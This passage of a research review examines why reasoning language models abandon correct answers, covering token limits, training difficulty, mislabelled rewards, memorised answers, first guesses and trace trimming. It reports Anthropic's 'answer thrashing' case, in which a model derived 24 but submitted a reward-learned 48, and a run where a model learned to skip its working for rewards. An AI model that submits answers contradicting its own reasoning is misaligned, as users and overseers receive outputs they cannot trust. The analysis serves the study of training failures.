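| GSM-Plus, tokens | 1,792 | 2,124 | 1,893 |

On AIME 2025, the first stage nearly halved the average response length but lowered accuracy by the equivalent of four correct answers out of 30. The second stage recovered the equivalent of three of those answers, with slightly shorter responses. Average accuracy across the team's six benchmarks rose from 61.7% to 68.6%, but the whole gain came from one set of olympiad problems, on which the original model scored 4.6%. Without that set, the average fell from 73.1% to 72.8%.

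The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the easier problems from that of the token limit, because Bounhar and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on hard problems with the same limit. At the start of training, more than 15% of responses hit the limit, and a response cut off before its final answer earns no reward. The original model scored about 33% on AIME 2025 when limited to 16,000 tokens, against 73% with 42,000, so finishing sooner would have earned it many more rewards with almost any mix of problems. The team describes the limit as part of the pressure towards shorter responses.

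Wan and colleagues' results also suggest that the token limit matters. When they doubled it from the start of training, excess length on easy problems was 4.5 to 22.8 points higher after 240 steps, depending on the set of problems. Easy problems may still have contributed to Bounhar and colleagues' result. *DLER* reports that, with a limit of 4,000 tokens, responses settled at about 2,000, and attributes this to overfitting to easy problems. Its remedy was to discard the problems that the model always solved, the opposite of Bounhar and colleagues' remedy.

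The token limit seems to explain the GSM-Plus results better than a lost habit of rechecking does. If easier training problems had taught the model to stop rechecking easy answers, its responses to grade-school problems should have become shorter. Instead, they were 19% longer after the first stage and 6% longer after the second. Responses became much shorter only where they had been long enough for the limit to matter. Bounhar and colleagues interpret the same pattern as a sign that the model adapts its effort to the problem.

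A token limit also affects which problems count as easy. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) shows that problems appear much harder for the same model when its responses have to be shorter. When Bounhar and colleagues retested 256 unsolved problems with a 42,000-token limit, the model solved some of them. So when they gave extra weight to easier problems, they were partly favoring problems with short solutions.

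### Hard problems can do harm without rechecking

Two studies from 2026 found that hard training problems can damage performance on easier ones, but neither points clearly to rechecking as the cause.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem at a time. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into "features" that each tend to respond to a particular kind of text. Training on single hard problems strengthened one feature that responds to connectives such as "therefore" and "so", and another that responds mainly to "is". The paper calls this verbose filler and uses it to explain why responses grew longer.

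Neither feature is specific to rechecking. When the researchers trained on whole sets of problems, medium-difficulty sets strengthened features linked to verifying proofs, while hard sets often weakened features linked to reasoning. Under the hypothesis, hard problems should strengthen checking.

Hard problems were also riskier to train on. The researchers trained on ten easy, ten medium and ten hard problems, one problem per run. All twenty runs on easy or medium problems raised accuracy on MATH-500, but five of the ten on hard problems lowered it. In one of those five, the average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46 and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. The model had earned rewards for giving the right answer with no working, and its accuracy fell because it learned to skip the working on other problems too.

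Training on a whole set of hard problems did less damage. The model had failed all eight attempts at each of these problems, so it had few rewards to learn from. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 64.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 68.8% to 67.2% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Training on all the problems raised accuracy to 70.0% and 74.8%, respectively.

Some of the harmful "hard" problems were easy problems with wrong reference answers. One problem was to find the total cost of taking pills for 14 days at $41 a day. The model correctly answered $574, but the reference answer was 41.

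In the second study, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested longer training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on hard problems that it could learn to solve at least occasionally. As they extended training from 512 steps to 2,048, average accuracy on MATH-500 gradually fell, but the model solved more of the problems that the original model had never solved in repeated attempts.

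Nguyen and colleagues attribute the loss to forgetting, in which updates that help with hard problems overwrite what the model needs for easy ones. They found a similar effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. When they trained it mainly on digits that had been rare in its earlier training, it got steadily worse at the common ones. That network writes no reasoning trace, so this kind of loss can occur without a model rechecking its answers. The language-model result comes from a single run with a 3,072-token limit, and the team measured only final answers, so it doesn't show where the traces went wrong.

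If training on hard problems makes a model forget how to solve easy ones, its first answers to easy problems should get worse. If the training makes it recheck too much, its first answers should stay just as good, but it should change more of the right ones.

### Varying only the difficulty

To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to vary the difficulty of the training problems, keep everything else the same, and count right-to-wrong changes on easy problems:

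1. Choose problems with verified answers and measure how often one base model solves each of them, with a token limit that it rarely reaches.
2. Build a hard set that the model solves about 25% of the time and an easier set that it solves about 75% of the time, matched by topic. The rewards in both have a standard deviation of about 0.43, so neither set starts with a larger learning signal.
3. Train copies of the model on each set with the same algorithm, number of steps and token limit, and repeat each run several times.
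4. Train further copies on the hard set plus some problems that the model solves about 15 times in 16, to test whether keeping them discourages reversals.
5. Test every copy on new easy problems. Record whether its first answer is right, whether it rechecks, and whether it finishes with a wrong answer.
6. Have every copy continue the same correct partial solutions, as in the proposed imitation experiment, and count the wrong endings.

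The token limit needs particular care because hard problems usually take more tokens to solve. A tight limit would cut off more responses in the hard set and push the model trained on it to write shorter ones, which could hide the effect.

The hypothesis predicts that models trained on the hard set will recheck more of their correct answers on easy problems and give more wrong final answers. If they recheck more but rarely change a right answer, training on hard problems wastes tokens but doesn't make them abandon correct answers.

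## Can a memorised or guessed answer override correct reasoning?

A memorised answer can override correct reasoning. Anthropic has published a transcript in which a model works out the right answer several times, then submits a wrong one that training had rewarded. A quick first guess can also make a model recheck a correct answer for longer, but there is much less evidence that the guess makes the model change that answer.

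### Deriving 24 and answering 48

Anthropic found a case of what it calls "answer thrashing" while reviewing training transcripts for Claude Opus 4.6. The model was calculating the area of a triangle, S, and had reached −½S = −12, which gives S = 24. It wrote 48 instead, worked out 24 again, and went back and forth between the two. At one point it wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident." In its last step it multiplied both sides by −2 and got 24, but put 48 in the answer box.

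The reference answer, or label, for this problem was wrong, so training had rewarded 48 more than 24. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong labels, and suggests that the answer the model had learned in training conflicted with its reasoning.

Two tests of the model's internal activity, both on a single transcript, support this explanation. An attribution graph, which traces the internal features that contributed to an output, linked the answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active in the problem statement, before the model had done any reasoning. Anthropic also applied an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's internal activity in words, to a token from the problem statement. Its descriptions included "Classic geometry problem recognition… the standard answer is 48."

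The transcript fits the definition of abandonment, but the model doesn't seem to have lost confidence in its derivation. It repeatedly identified 24 as correct but failed to write it, so better checking would probably not have helped.

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts. That is about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6's training, which implies a rate of around 0.03% there. In most cases the model recovers and gives the right output, though it occasionally gives up and returns something like an empty list. Small open models abandon correct answers in about 2–4% of traces on competition mathematics, which is hundreds of times more often. However, Anthropic's estimate covers only visible struggles, so it would exclude a case where a model quietly replaced 24 with 48.

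The later system card also revises the explanation. Mythos Preview sometimes thrashed over variable names in code, where there was no wrong label, so Anthropic now thinks memorised sequences in general can cause thrashing.

Anthropic did not see this kind of distressed behaviour in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6, and expects it to be rare outside training for both models. That makes sense if the cause is a memorised answer to one training problem, because few users will pose that exact problem. Memorised code patterns could come up more widely.

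### What a wrong label rewards

An outcome reward penalises a model for overturning a right answer when the label is correct, but rewards it for switching to the labelled answer when the label is wrong. The table shows what happens to four earlier attempts at the fence problem if the answer key gives 4 instead of the right answer, 5.

| What happens in the rollout | Final answer | Advantage if the key says 5 | Advantage if the key says 4 |
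|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches 5 and stops | 5 | +1 | −1 |
| Reaches 5, rechecks, keeps 5 | 5 | +1 | −1 |
| Reaches 5, rechecks, changes it to 4 | 4 | −1 | +1 |
| Never reaches 5 | 4 | −1 | +1 |

Most of the other proposed causes make abandonment a side effect, but with a wrong label it is exactly what earns the reward.

A wrong label has no effect under GRPO until the model gives the labelled answer, because until then every reward in the group is zero. Suppose a model derives 24 in every rollout but answers 48 in 2% of them. The chance that a group of 16 contains at least one 48 is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%. If exactly one rollout answers 48, it gets an advantage of +3.87 and the other 15 get −0.26 each. All 16 contain the same derivation, so the advantages applied to it add up to zero, and training reinforces only the step of writing 48 afterwards. This could explain why Opus 4.6 could still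 derive 24, if Anthropic's training method assigns credit in a similar way.

Wrong labels could also, in principle, teach a general habit of abandoning right answers. Let m be the share of problems with wrong labels, f the overturn rate, and h the probability that rechecking turns a right answer into the labelled wrong one. If the model rechecks with probability w and can't tell which labels are wrong, the average push towards rechecking a right answer is

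push = w(1 − w) × [mh − (1 − m)f]

If the overturn rate is the same on all problems, h can't be greater than f, because the labelled answer is only one of the possible wrong answers. Training then encourages overturning right answers only if more than half of the labels are wrong. With 10% wrong labels, it still discourages this, with at least 80% of its usual strength. A few wrong labels are therefore unlikely to create a general habit of overturning right answers. They are more likely to teach the model wrong answers to particular problems that it learns to recognise.

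### Random and systematic errors

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards. They call an error random if, once we know whether a response is right, the error doesn't depend on the question or on anything else about the response. A systematic error depends on some property of the response, such as its format. For random errors, the direction and speed of learning depend on

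J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

In theory, a model learns more slowly as J falls towards zero, stops learning when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative. Flipping 10% of rewards at random gives J = 0.8.

On a single mislabelled problem, the checker rejects every right answer, so J is zero, or negative if the model sometimes gives the labelled answer. A model can therefore get worse at that problem while improving overall.

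Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when they reversed 30%.

Another study took its incorrect labels from the model's own wrong answers, which the model is especially likely to match. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A method that corrects for known error rates didn't help, even when given the true rates. Rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked.

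Gupta and Joshi class these labels among errors that a model can't learn to exploit. That is reasonable for new problems, where the model can't know which wrong answer would earn a reward. But when a problem comes up repeatedly in training, the model can memorise its label, as Opus 4.6 seems to have done.

Wrong labels are common enough to matter. The review cites errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of mathematics solutions marked step by step. But the training results measure only accuracy, so they don't show how often wrong labels lead a model to abandon an answer it has derived correctly.

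### When a first guess conflicts with the reasoning

A model may also start with a wrong answer that it didn't learn from a reward. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The First Impression Problem* that reasoning models form a guess as soon as they read a question, and recheck more when their reasoning contradicts it. They call this guess an internal bias. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 counts the Rs in "strawberry" and finds three. It then writes that it had thought there were two, and recounts several times before answering three.

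To measure the effect, they did the following:

1. They made the model answer each question without reasoning, 64 times, using four differently worded prompts.
2. They measured how far these guesses were from the model's answer after full reasoning. For multiple-choice questions, they used the share of guesses that differed from it.
3. They divided the questions into two halves by this distance and compared the lengths of the responses.

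The table shows how much longer responses were in the half where the guesses were further from the final answer. KnowLogic is a set of logic questions.

| Model | Letter counting, Chinese | Letter counting, English | KnowLogic | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.1% | 17.4% | 42.1% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 21.0% | 14.6% | 25.9% | 32.1% | 38.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 30.1% | 20.9% | 21.2% | 43.1% | 26.7% |

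Harder questions could produce both worse guesses and longer responses. Dang and colleagues reply that, within a task, models usually took about the same number of tokens to reach their first answer regardless of how far off the guesses were, so the extra length came after that answer. The AIME results are weak evidence on their own because each half contains only 15 problems. None of the three gaps for AIME 2024 is as large as twice its standard error.

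Dang and colleagues then ran two experiments on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to test whether the guess causes the rechecking. In one, they deleted the question from the prompt once the model had reached an answer. This cut the reasoning after that point by 31–54%, depending on the task. Accuracy fell by about half a point on letter counting, but rose by 2.1 points on KnowLogic, by one problem on AIME 2024 and by three on AIME 2025. However, a model that can't see the question can't check its work against it, so the reasoning might have become shorter even if the guess played no part.

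The other experiment changed what the model had learned about particular words. Dang and colleagues chose 500 words for which the model's guesses were close to its final count and 500 for which they were far off. They fine-tuned the model on 50 rewordings of a statement about each word, such as "There are 3 letters 'r' in the word 'strawberry'." For comparison, they trained other copies on statements about words that weren't in the test.

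| Words tested | Training statements | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses close to the final count | False, about other words | 355.5 | 89.5% |
| Guesses close to the final count | False, about these words | 454.9 | 83.4% |
| Guesses far from the final count | True, about other words | 600.8 | 67.0% |
| Guesses far from the final count | True, about these words | 412.1 | 76.6% |

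False statements about the tested words made responses 28% longer, and true ones made them 31% shorter. This test gives better evidence than deleting the question does, because the model could still see the whole problem and the comparison copies had similar training. The 28% increase may come from a minority of very long responses, since the standard deviation of response length more than tripled, from 147 tokens to 478.

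### Longer traces or changed answers?

Most of these results show longer traces rather than changed answers. Dang and colleagues identified where a model first reached an answer by finding the earliest passage that contained its final answer. If a trace reached 24 but ended with 48, this method would find the first 48 and ignore the 24, so it can't detect when a model abandons an earlier answer.

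The accuracy figures in the fine-tuning experiment come closest to showing that a memorised wrong answer can override correct reasoning. Training on false statements about the tested words lowered accuracy by 6.1 points, or about 30 words out of 500. The model may have counted the letters in those words correctly and then given the false answer, or it may have miscounted. After training on 50 false statements about each word, it still answered 83.4% of the questions correctly, so the false statements usually didn't override its reasoning.

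Dang and colleagues attribute the accuracy gains from deleting the question largely to traces that had previously repeated the same text until they ran out of tokens. The gains therefore don't show that a guess had been overriding correct answers either. In letter counting, such loops occurred in 6.6% of responses when the guesses were far from the last number the model wrote, and in 2.8% when they were close. A model that loops can lose a correct answer, but only because it never submits it.

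Guesses also seem to lose influence as the model reasons. Dang and colleagues took 100 words for which the model's most common guess was 2 but its final answer was correctly 3, and made it answer after each sentence of its reasoning. On average, the guess had no visible effect once the model had spelled out the word. The effect faded more gradually for words with a stronger initial guess. But they chose only traces that ended correctly, so this test couldn't show how often a guess overrides the reasoning.

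### Memorised answers and quick guesses

In both accounts, an answer that didn't come from the written reasoning conflicts with one that did. Opus 4.6 had apparently learned 48 as the answer to one particular problem, and it submitted 48 while its reasoning still supported 24. Internal bias is a general tendency to guess. It makes a model doubt its reasoning, but the model usually keeps the result.

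The fine-tuning experiment connects the two because it taught a model wrong answers to specific questions, although it used repeated statements rather than rewards. A weakly learned wrong answer might only make the model recheck its work more, while a strongly learned one might override its reasoning. Nobody has tested this by varying how strongly the model learns the answer.

Neither memorised answers nor wrong guesses yet explain why small models abandon correct answers. A memorised answer matters only on problems the model has seen or ones that closely resemble them. A wrong guess could arise on any problem, but there is no direct evidence that it often makes models change correct answers. Both could explain why models abandon correct answers mainly on particular problems.

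Researchers could use existing traces to test whether memorised or guessed answers override correct reasoning. For each problem where a model abandoned a correct answer, they could make it guess immediately 64 times and check whether its wrong final answer matched the most common guess. They would need to compare the match rate with the rate for ordinary wrong answers. If the rate was unusually high, they could change the numbers in the problem. A model that had memorised an answer might keep giving it, while one that was guessing should usually give a different answer.

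## Does cutting training examples after the first correct solution help?

Trimming training examples can nearly halve the length of a capable model's traces on mathematics problems, with little measurable loss of accuracy. Trimming looks riskier when the examples teach a model to reason in the first place, because the text after the first correct answer seems to improve the first answers that the trained model gives. None of the studies discussed here counted how many correct answers a model abandoned before and after trimming, so they don't show that trimming prevents abandonment.

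### How trimming works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample several traces for each problem.
2. Divide each trace into solutions, each of which states an answer, and find the first correct one.
3. Delete everything after it.
4. Repair the ending, so that the shortened trace leads into a final answer.
5. Fine-tune the model on the results.

The trimmed fence trace would contain lines 1 and 2, followed by the final answer, 5. A model trained on it learns to finish after line 2, whereas training on the full trace teaches the model to write "Wait" there.

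Without step 4, the model would learn to break off abruptly. Kang and colleagues repaired the ending by adding the marker that closes the reasoning and having the model that wrote the trace continue from there. They dropped any example whose final answer differed from the answer at the cut, which removed less than 0.5% of them. (Wei and colleagues instead edit rollouts during reinforcement learning.)

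Ordinary fine-tuning only shows the model what to write. Preference training also shows it what to avoid, using pairs of responses to the same problem, here a short one and a long one. One such method, SimPO, minimises the following loss for each pair:

loss = −log s(β × [L(short) − L(long)] − γ)

L is the average log-probability per token that the model gives a response, s is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β and γ are positive constants. The loss is small when L is clearly higher for the short response than for the long one. The loss uses an average because the total log-probability of a response falls with every token added, so comparing totals would depend partly on length.

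### Keeping one reflection

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the early work on trimming. When asked to add 2 and 3, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview produced 13 solutions in 901 tokens, although the first took only 39. Across three sets of mathematics problems, the first solution was correct in more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer.

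Chen and colleagues sampled ten responses to each training problem from the same model and discarded those that did not give a correct answer. In each preference pair, the longest sample was the response to avoid, and the preferred response was either the shortest complete sample or a trimmed one. The table shows the results on MATH-500.

| Preferred response | Its average tokens | Accuracy after training | Tokens after training |
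|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | – | 93.0% | 2,408 |
| Shortest complete sample | 1,051 | 92.4% | 1,872 |
| First correct solution and one reflection | 879 | 92.8% | 1,331 |
| First correct solution and any new approaches | 857 | 91.8% | 1,286 |
| First correct solution only | 681 | 91.0% | 1,016 |

The "one reflection" is the next solution that reaches the correct answer, so it always confirms the first. Keeping it added about 300 tokens per response and raised accuracy by 1.8 points compared with keeping only the first correct solution. That difference is nine problems out of 500, which could be chance. The team designed this version because they worried that a model trained only on first solutions might revert to behaving like an ordinary language model. They used this version for their other tests because it was the most accurate of the three trimmed versions on MATH-500.

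Ordinary fine-tuning on the shortest samples hardly changed the model, which still averaged 2,360 tokens per response on MATH-500. The model already gave such responses some of the time, so it may have had little to learn from them without a long response for comparison.

The next table shows how the version with one reflection did on easier and harder tests. ASDiv contains elementary-school word problems.

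| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv | 96.9% | 96.8% | 742 | 382 |
| GSM8K | 94.8% | 96.0% | 773 | 417 |
| MATH-500 | 93.0% | 92.8% | 2,408 | 1,331 |
| GPQA | 59.6% | 59.1% | 3,228 | 2,086 |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 43.3% | 9,481 | 5,155 |

Responses became 35–49% shorter. The loss on AIME was one problem out of 30, which is too small a difference to show whether the cuts hurt accuracy. The team tested the version with no reflection only on MATH-500, so it is unclear whether the extra check matters more on hard problems.

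With the overturn rate of 2% and repair rate of 20% used earlier, the break-even formula suggests that a model that stopped rechecking entirely would gain 1.6 points where 98% of its first answers are right and lose 9 points where half of them are. The changes on GSM8K and AIME are in these directions, but both are small enough to be chance. The trained model also hadn't stopped rechecking, since it still gave about two solutions per response.

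Trimmed examples may also teach a model to stop after wrong answers. Every example ends just after a correct answer, and few show the model rejecting a wrong answer and continuing. Examples cut after the first correct solution contain 1.1 solutions on average, so at most about one in ten includes an earlier failed attempt. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones may learn to stop once it has any answer.

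### What to cut besides the ending

Two other studies removed material from within the trace. *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?* (2025) tested two distilled models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and compared removing verification steps, removing other reasoning steps, and pruning the whole chain. Removing only verification steps gave the best balance of accuracy and length. Aggressive pruning of the whole chain lowered accuracy.

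*DRP* (2025) used GPT-4o to prune traces step by step, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on them. On MATH-500, the model's accuracy rose from 92.4% to 93.0% while its responses shrank from 2,486 tokens to 1,781. On AIME 2024, it still solved 15 of 30 problems, using 43% fewer tokens.

For comparison, another copy of the model was trained on short solutions that GPT-4o wrote itself, which averaged 186 tokens against 330 for the pruned traces. This copy did almost as well as the original on GSM8K, the kind of problem it had trained on, but scored only 88.6% on MATH-500. According to the paper, this was because the short solutions often left out critical steps. Testing only on problems like those in the training set would have missed most of this loss.

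### Why reflections can be useful training material

Kang and colleagues ran the most informative test of where to cut. They built six training sets that kept different amounts of the text after the first answer, to see what student models learn from it.

They started with traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that ended correctly and stated the correct answer more than six times. They cut each trace at one of its first six candidate answers and repaired the ending. All the examples gave the right final answer. To keep the comparison fair, they reduced the set for each cutting point to 28 million tokens. The set cut at the first answer therefore had 6,754 problems, with about 4,100 tokens each, and the set cut at the sixth had 3,405, with about 8,200 tokens each.

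They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, neither of which is a reasoning model. The table shows, in percentage points, how much higher the students' average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks was with the sixth cut than with the first.

| Source of the traces | Total gain | From better first answers | From later reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.05 | 3.75 | 0.3 |
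| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.8 | 2.65 | 1.15 |

Students that trained on more reflection did better, even though they had seen half as many problems. They improved mainly because their first answers were better. They used about as many tokens as the other students to reach a first answer, so the improvement didn't come from working longer before answering. With Qwen3-8B's traces, they wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens after the first answer and gained a further 0.3 points.

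This complicates the case for trimming, because a second or third derivation may be redundant in its own trace but still teach a student something about solving such problems. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflections expose the student to different approaches to the same problem, but they didn't test this explanation. One test would be to train students on several separate solutions to each problem, with no reflection between them. If the explanation is right, that kind of data might keep the improvement in first answers without teaching the student to recheck.

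A more selective form of trimming would keep the reflections that fix mistakes and remove those that only confirm an answer. Kang and colleagues also built five training sets from about 6,000 problems, each of which had one trace that corrected a wrong answer and another that only confirmed a right one. The share of corrective traces ranged from 0% to 100%. Accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points between the sets for either model. The models did not get better at correcting themselves either. After a wrong candidate answer, the chance that the next one was right stayed at 5–6% for Llama and about 4–5% for Qwen, with no upward trend as the share of corrective traces grew.

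The results don't contradict those of Chen and colleagues, who trimmed responses for a model that could already reason at length. Kang and colleagues' student models had far more to learn, with average accuracies before training of 7.9% for Llama and 35.3% for Qwen. Cutting text removes material such models could learn from, while a trained reasoning model has probably already learned most of what it could from similar text.

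### Shorter traces from a teacher that knows the answer

Chen and colleagues' method is a simple form of self-distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs or predictions. In several newer versions, one copy of the model acts as a teacher and is given the solution, while the student is given only the problem. The teacher's reasoning is short because it has little to search for.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 800 of the model's ordinary correct responses, which averaged about 12,000 tokens. They fine-tuned another copy on 800 correct responses averaging about 2,000 tokens, which the model had written with a full solution in its prompt.

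| Training responses | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Written without the solution | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

The short responses did severe damage even though all of them were correct. Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to the loss of expressed uncertainty. On a sample of 100 hard problems, the model used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps" 182.5 times per response when it didn't have the solution and 8.8 times when it did. Adjusted for length, the rate fell from about 14 per 1,000 tokens to about 5.

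The short responses differ from the long ones in more than tone, however. A model that can see the solution also leaves out the search for it, so its student may have learned to skip steps it still needed. Two further experiments separate doubt from search more cleanly:

- In a related paper by the same group, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), models wrote their own training traces without seeing a solution, but under an instruction not to express doubt. After fine-tuning on 800 correct traces of this kind, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and Qwen3-8B-Base's from 16.7% to 3.3%. These are losses of two and four problems, and the comparison is with the original models rather than with copies trained on ordinary traces.
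- Kim and colleagues trained the distilled model with GRPO but gave ten words of doubt an advantage of −0.5 or lower wherever they appeared, even in successful rollouts. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation.

The second experiment is the better evidence that suppressing doubt causes part of the loss. But it penalised words that express doubt everywhere, including before the model had found any answer, so it doesn't show that doubt after a correct answer is useful.

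The loss also depends on how familiar the test problems are. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 128 problems or fewer, self-distillation quickly raised its score on those problems and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, self-distillation's training score fell behind GRPO's. On AIME 2024 and MATH-500, which the model had not trained on, self-distillation lowered scores more when it had used fewer training problems. The team suggests that this is why earlier work found self-distillation effective in chemistry, where the dataset had only six main types of question. A model that stops expressing doubt can still solve the kinds of problem it has practised, but it does worse on unfamiliar ones.

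### Losses that appear only in long traces

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found similar losses with a method that scores the student's own traces token by token. The student writes a trace, and training moves its prediction of each next token towards the teacher's:

loss = sum over tokens of D(teacher's prediction given problem, solution and earlier tokens; student's prediction given problem and earlier tokens)

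D measures how far apart the two predictions are. All five reasoning models lost accuracy, by 0.8 to 6.4 points when averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and another competition. Qwen3-1.7B lost the most, falling from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative loss of 17%.

Training rollouts stopped at 4,096 tokens, while the tests allowed 38,912, so the models might simply have learned to write less. To check this, Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with different teachers under the same 4,096-token limit.

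| Teacher | Average accuracy of the student |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, without the solution | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, with the solution | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with the solution | 30.8% |

The larger teacher helped until it was given the solution, so the short limit alone can't explain the loss. Giving it only the final answer did less harm than giving it a full solution.

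A teacher model that is given the solution is likely to assign a low probability to "wait". In one trace that ended correctly, this kind of teacher strongly penalized a "but" that began a reconsideration. After training with the larger teacher that was given the solution, the student wrote "wait" 2.54 times per 1,000 tokens instead of 3.85. Kaur and colleagues stress that they have not shown that this caused the lower accuracy.

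With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. The losses appeared when the limit allowed long traces. Anyone who tests a shortening method only on easy problems or with a tight token limit could therefore miss its main drawback.

These experiments probably tested doubt before the first answer more than rechecking after it. Kaur and colleagues scored only the first 4,096 tokens of each rollout. In Kang and colleagues' data, Qwen3-8B took an average of 7,918 tokens to reach its first candidate answer on competition problems. The training problems may have been easier, but much of the penalised doubt must have come while the student was still searching for an answer. Trimming after the first correct solution doesn't change that part of the trace.

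### Training on accepted rewrites

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, combined the two ideas. Their teacher also sees the solution, but they replace the teacher with the latest version of the student after every update. This made responses much longer, so they also trained the model on shorter rewrites of its own responses. The model writes these without seeing the solution, and a rewrite becomes a training example only if it is shorter than the original, complete and correct.

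The table shows average accuracy and length on four competition benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy, teacher only | Accuracy, with rewrites | Tokens, teacher only | Tokens, with rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.8% | 66.0% | 19,046 | 17,561 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.0% | 61.9% | 19,360 | 17,265 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.3% | 26.9% | 12,600 | 19,504 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62.0% | 63.6% | 8,812 | 8,526 |

Adding rewrites raised accuracy in all four models and shortened responses in three. But the reduction in length depends on choosing the weight given to the rewrites carefully. Yin and colleagues tried seven weights in Qwen3-8B. With four of them, responses were longer than with no rewrites, and with six, accuracy was lower. These are single training runs, so an 8% reduction in length may not be reliable.

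When rewrites were the only training signal, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 19.5% to 2.4%, with responses of about 1,100 tokens. The team also tried rewarding the model directly for ending its response after the final boxed answer, as trimming does. With this reward, Qwen3-8B scored 4.7 points lower than with the teacher alone, and Qwen3-4B scored 27.3 points lower, probably because the models also became more likely to stop after a wrong answer.

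Yin and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off, and Qwen3-8B scored 62.1% with it switched on before any of this training. Much of the large overall improvement may therefore be a recovery of long reasoning that the model could already do. Having the reasoning mode off could also explain why self-distillation with a fixed teacher raised their Qwen3-8B from 19.5% to 30.4% but harmed Kaur and colleagues' reasoning models. In that mode, Qwen3-8B expressed little doubt to begin with, so the training had little of it to remove.

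### When trimming is likely to help

Trimming is most promising when a model that already reasons well is trained on its own traces, with the search for the first answer left intact. Keeping one confirming check is a sensible precaution that adds few tokens. Trimming is also more promising if the model will mostly face problems it gets right on the first attempt, since rechecking would then fix few mistakes.

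Cutting examples after the first correct solution is a poor choice for the first traces a student model learns from, at least until someone shows that separate solutions can replace the deleted reflections. Developers also shouldn't treat traces written with the answer already known as equivalent to trimmed ones, even if both are short and correct.

### Does trimming reduce abandonment?

Chen and colleagues came close to measuring the abandonment rate, which is the share of responses containing at least one correct solution minus the share that ended correctly. They recorded whether each response contained a correct solution to calculate the model's token efficiency, but they don't report the share that did or the difference between the two shares. Kang and colleagues report only the net effect of reflection on their student models' accuracy.

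Caldarella and colleagues compare harmful overthinking in two models trained in different ways. DualMind-VLM, which learned to choose whether to reason at all, had a rate of 8.6% and averaged 11.2 steps per trace. VL-Rethinker, whose training encouraged reflection, had a rate of 11.1% and averaged 23.4 steps. DualMind-VLM's lower rate did not make it more accurate (66.3%, against 66.6%), because it also had a correct forced answer somewhere in the trace on fewer questions (74.9%, against 77.7%). Shorter traces may offer fewer chances for a lucky correct answer. The models also differ in much besides trace length, and neither trained on trimmed examples.

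Trimming studies so far may have left out the most relevant traces. Chen and colleagues discarded samples that did not end with a correct answer, which probably removed those that had found it and then changed it. Such a trace could supply both halves of a preference pair, with the part up to the first correct solution as the preferred response and the whole trace as the rejected one. For the fence problem, the model would learn to prefer lines 1 and 2 to lines 1 to 4. None of these studies trained on such pairs.

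## Do length penalties prevent the abandonment of correct answers?

Length penalties shorten reasoning traces, often by a third or more, with little loss of accuracy on mathematics. It is still unknown whether they also make models abandon fewer correct answers, because the main studies report accuracy and length but not how many correct answers a model reached and then changed.

### Three ways to penalise length

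In *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI compares each response with the others for the same problem:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

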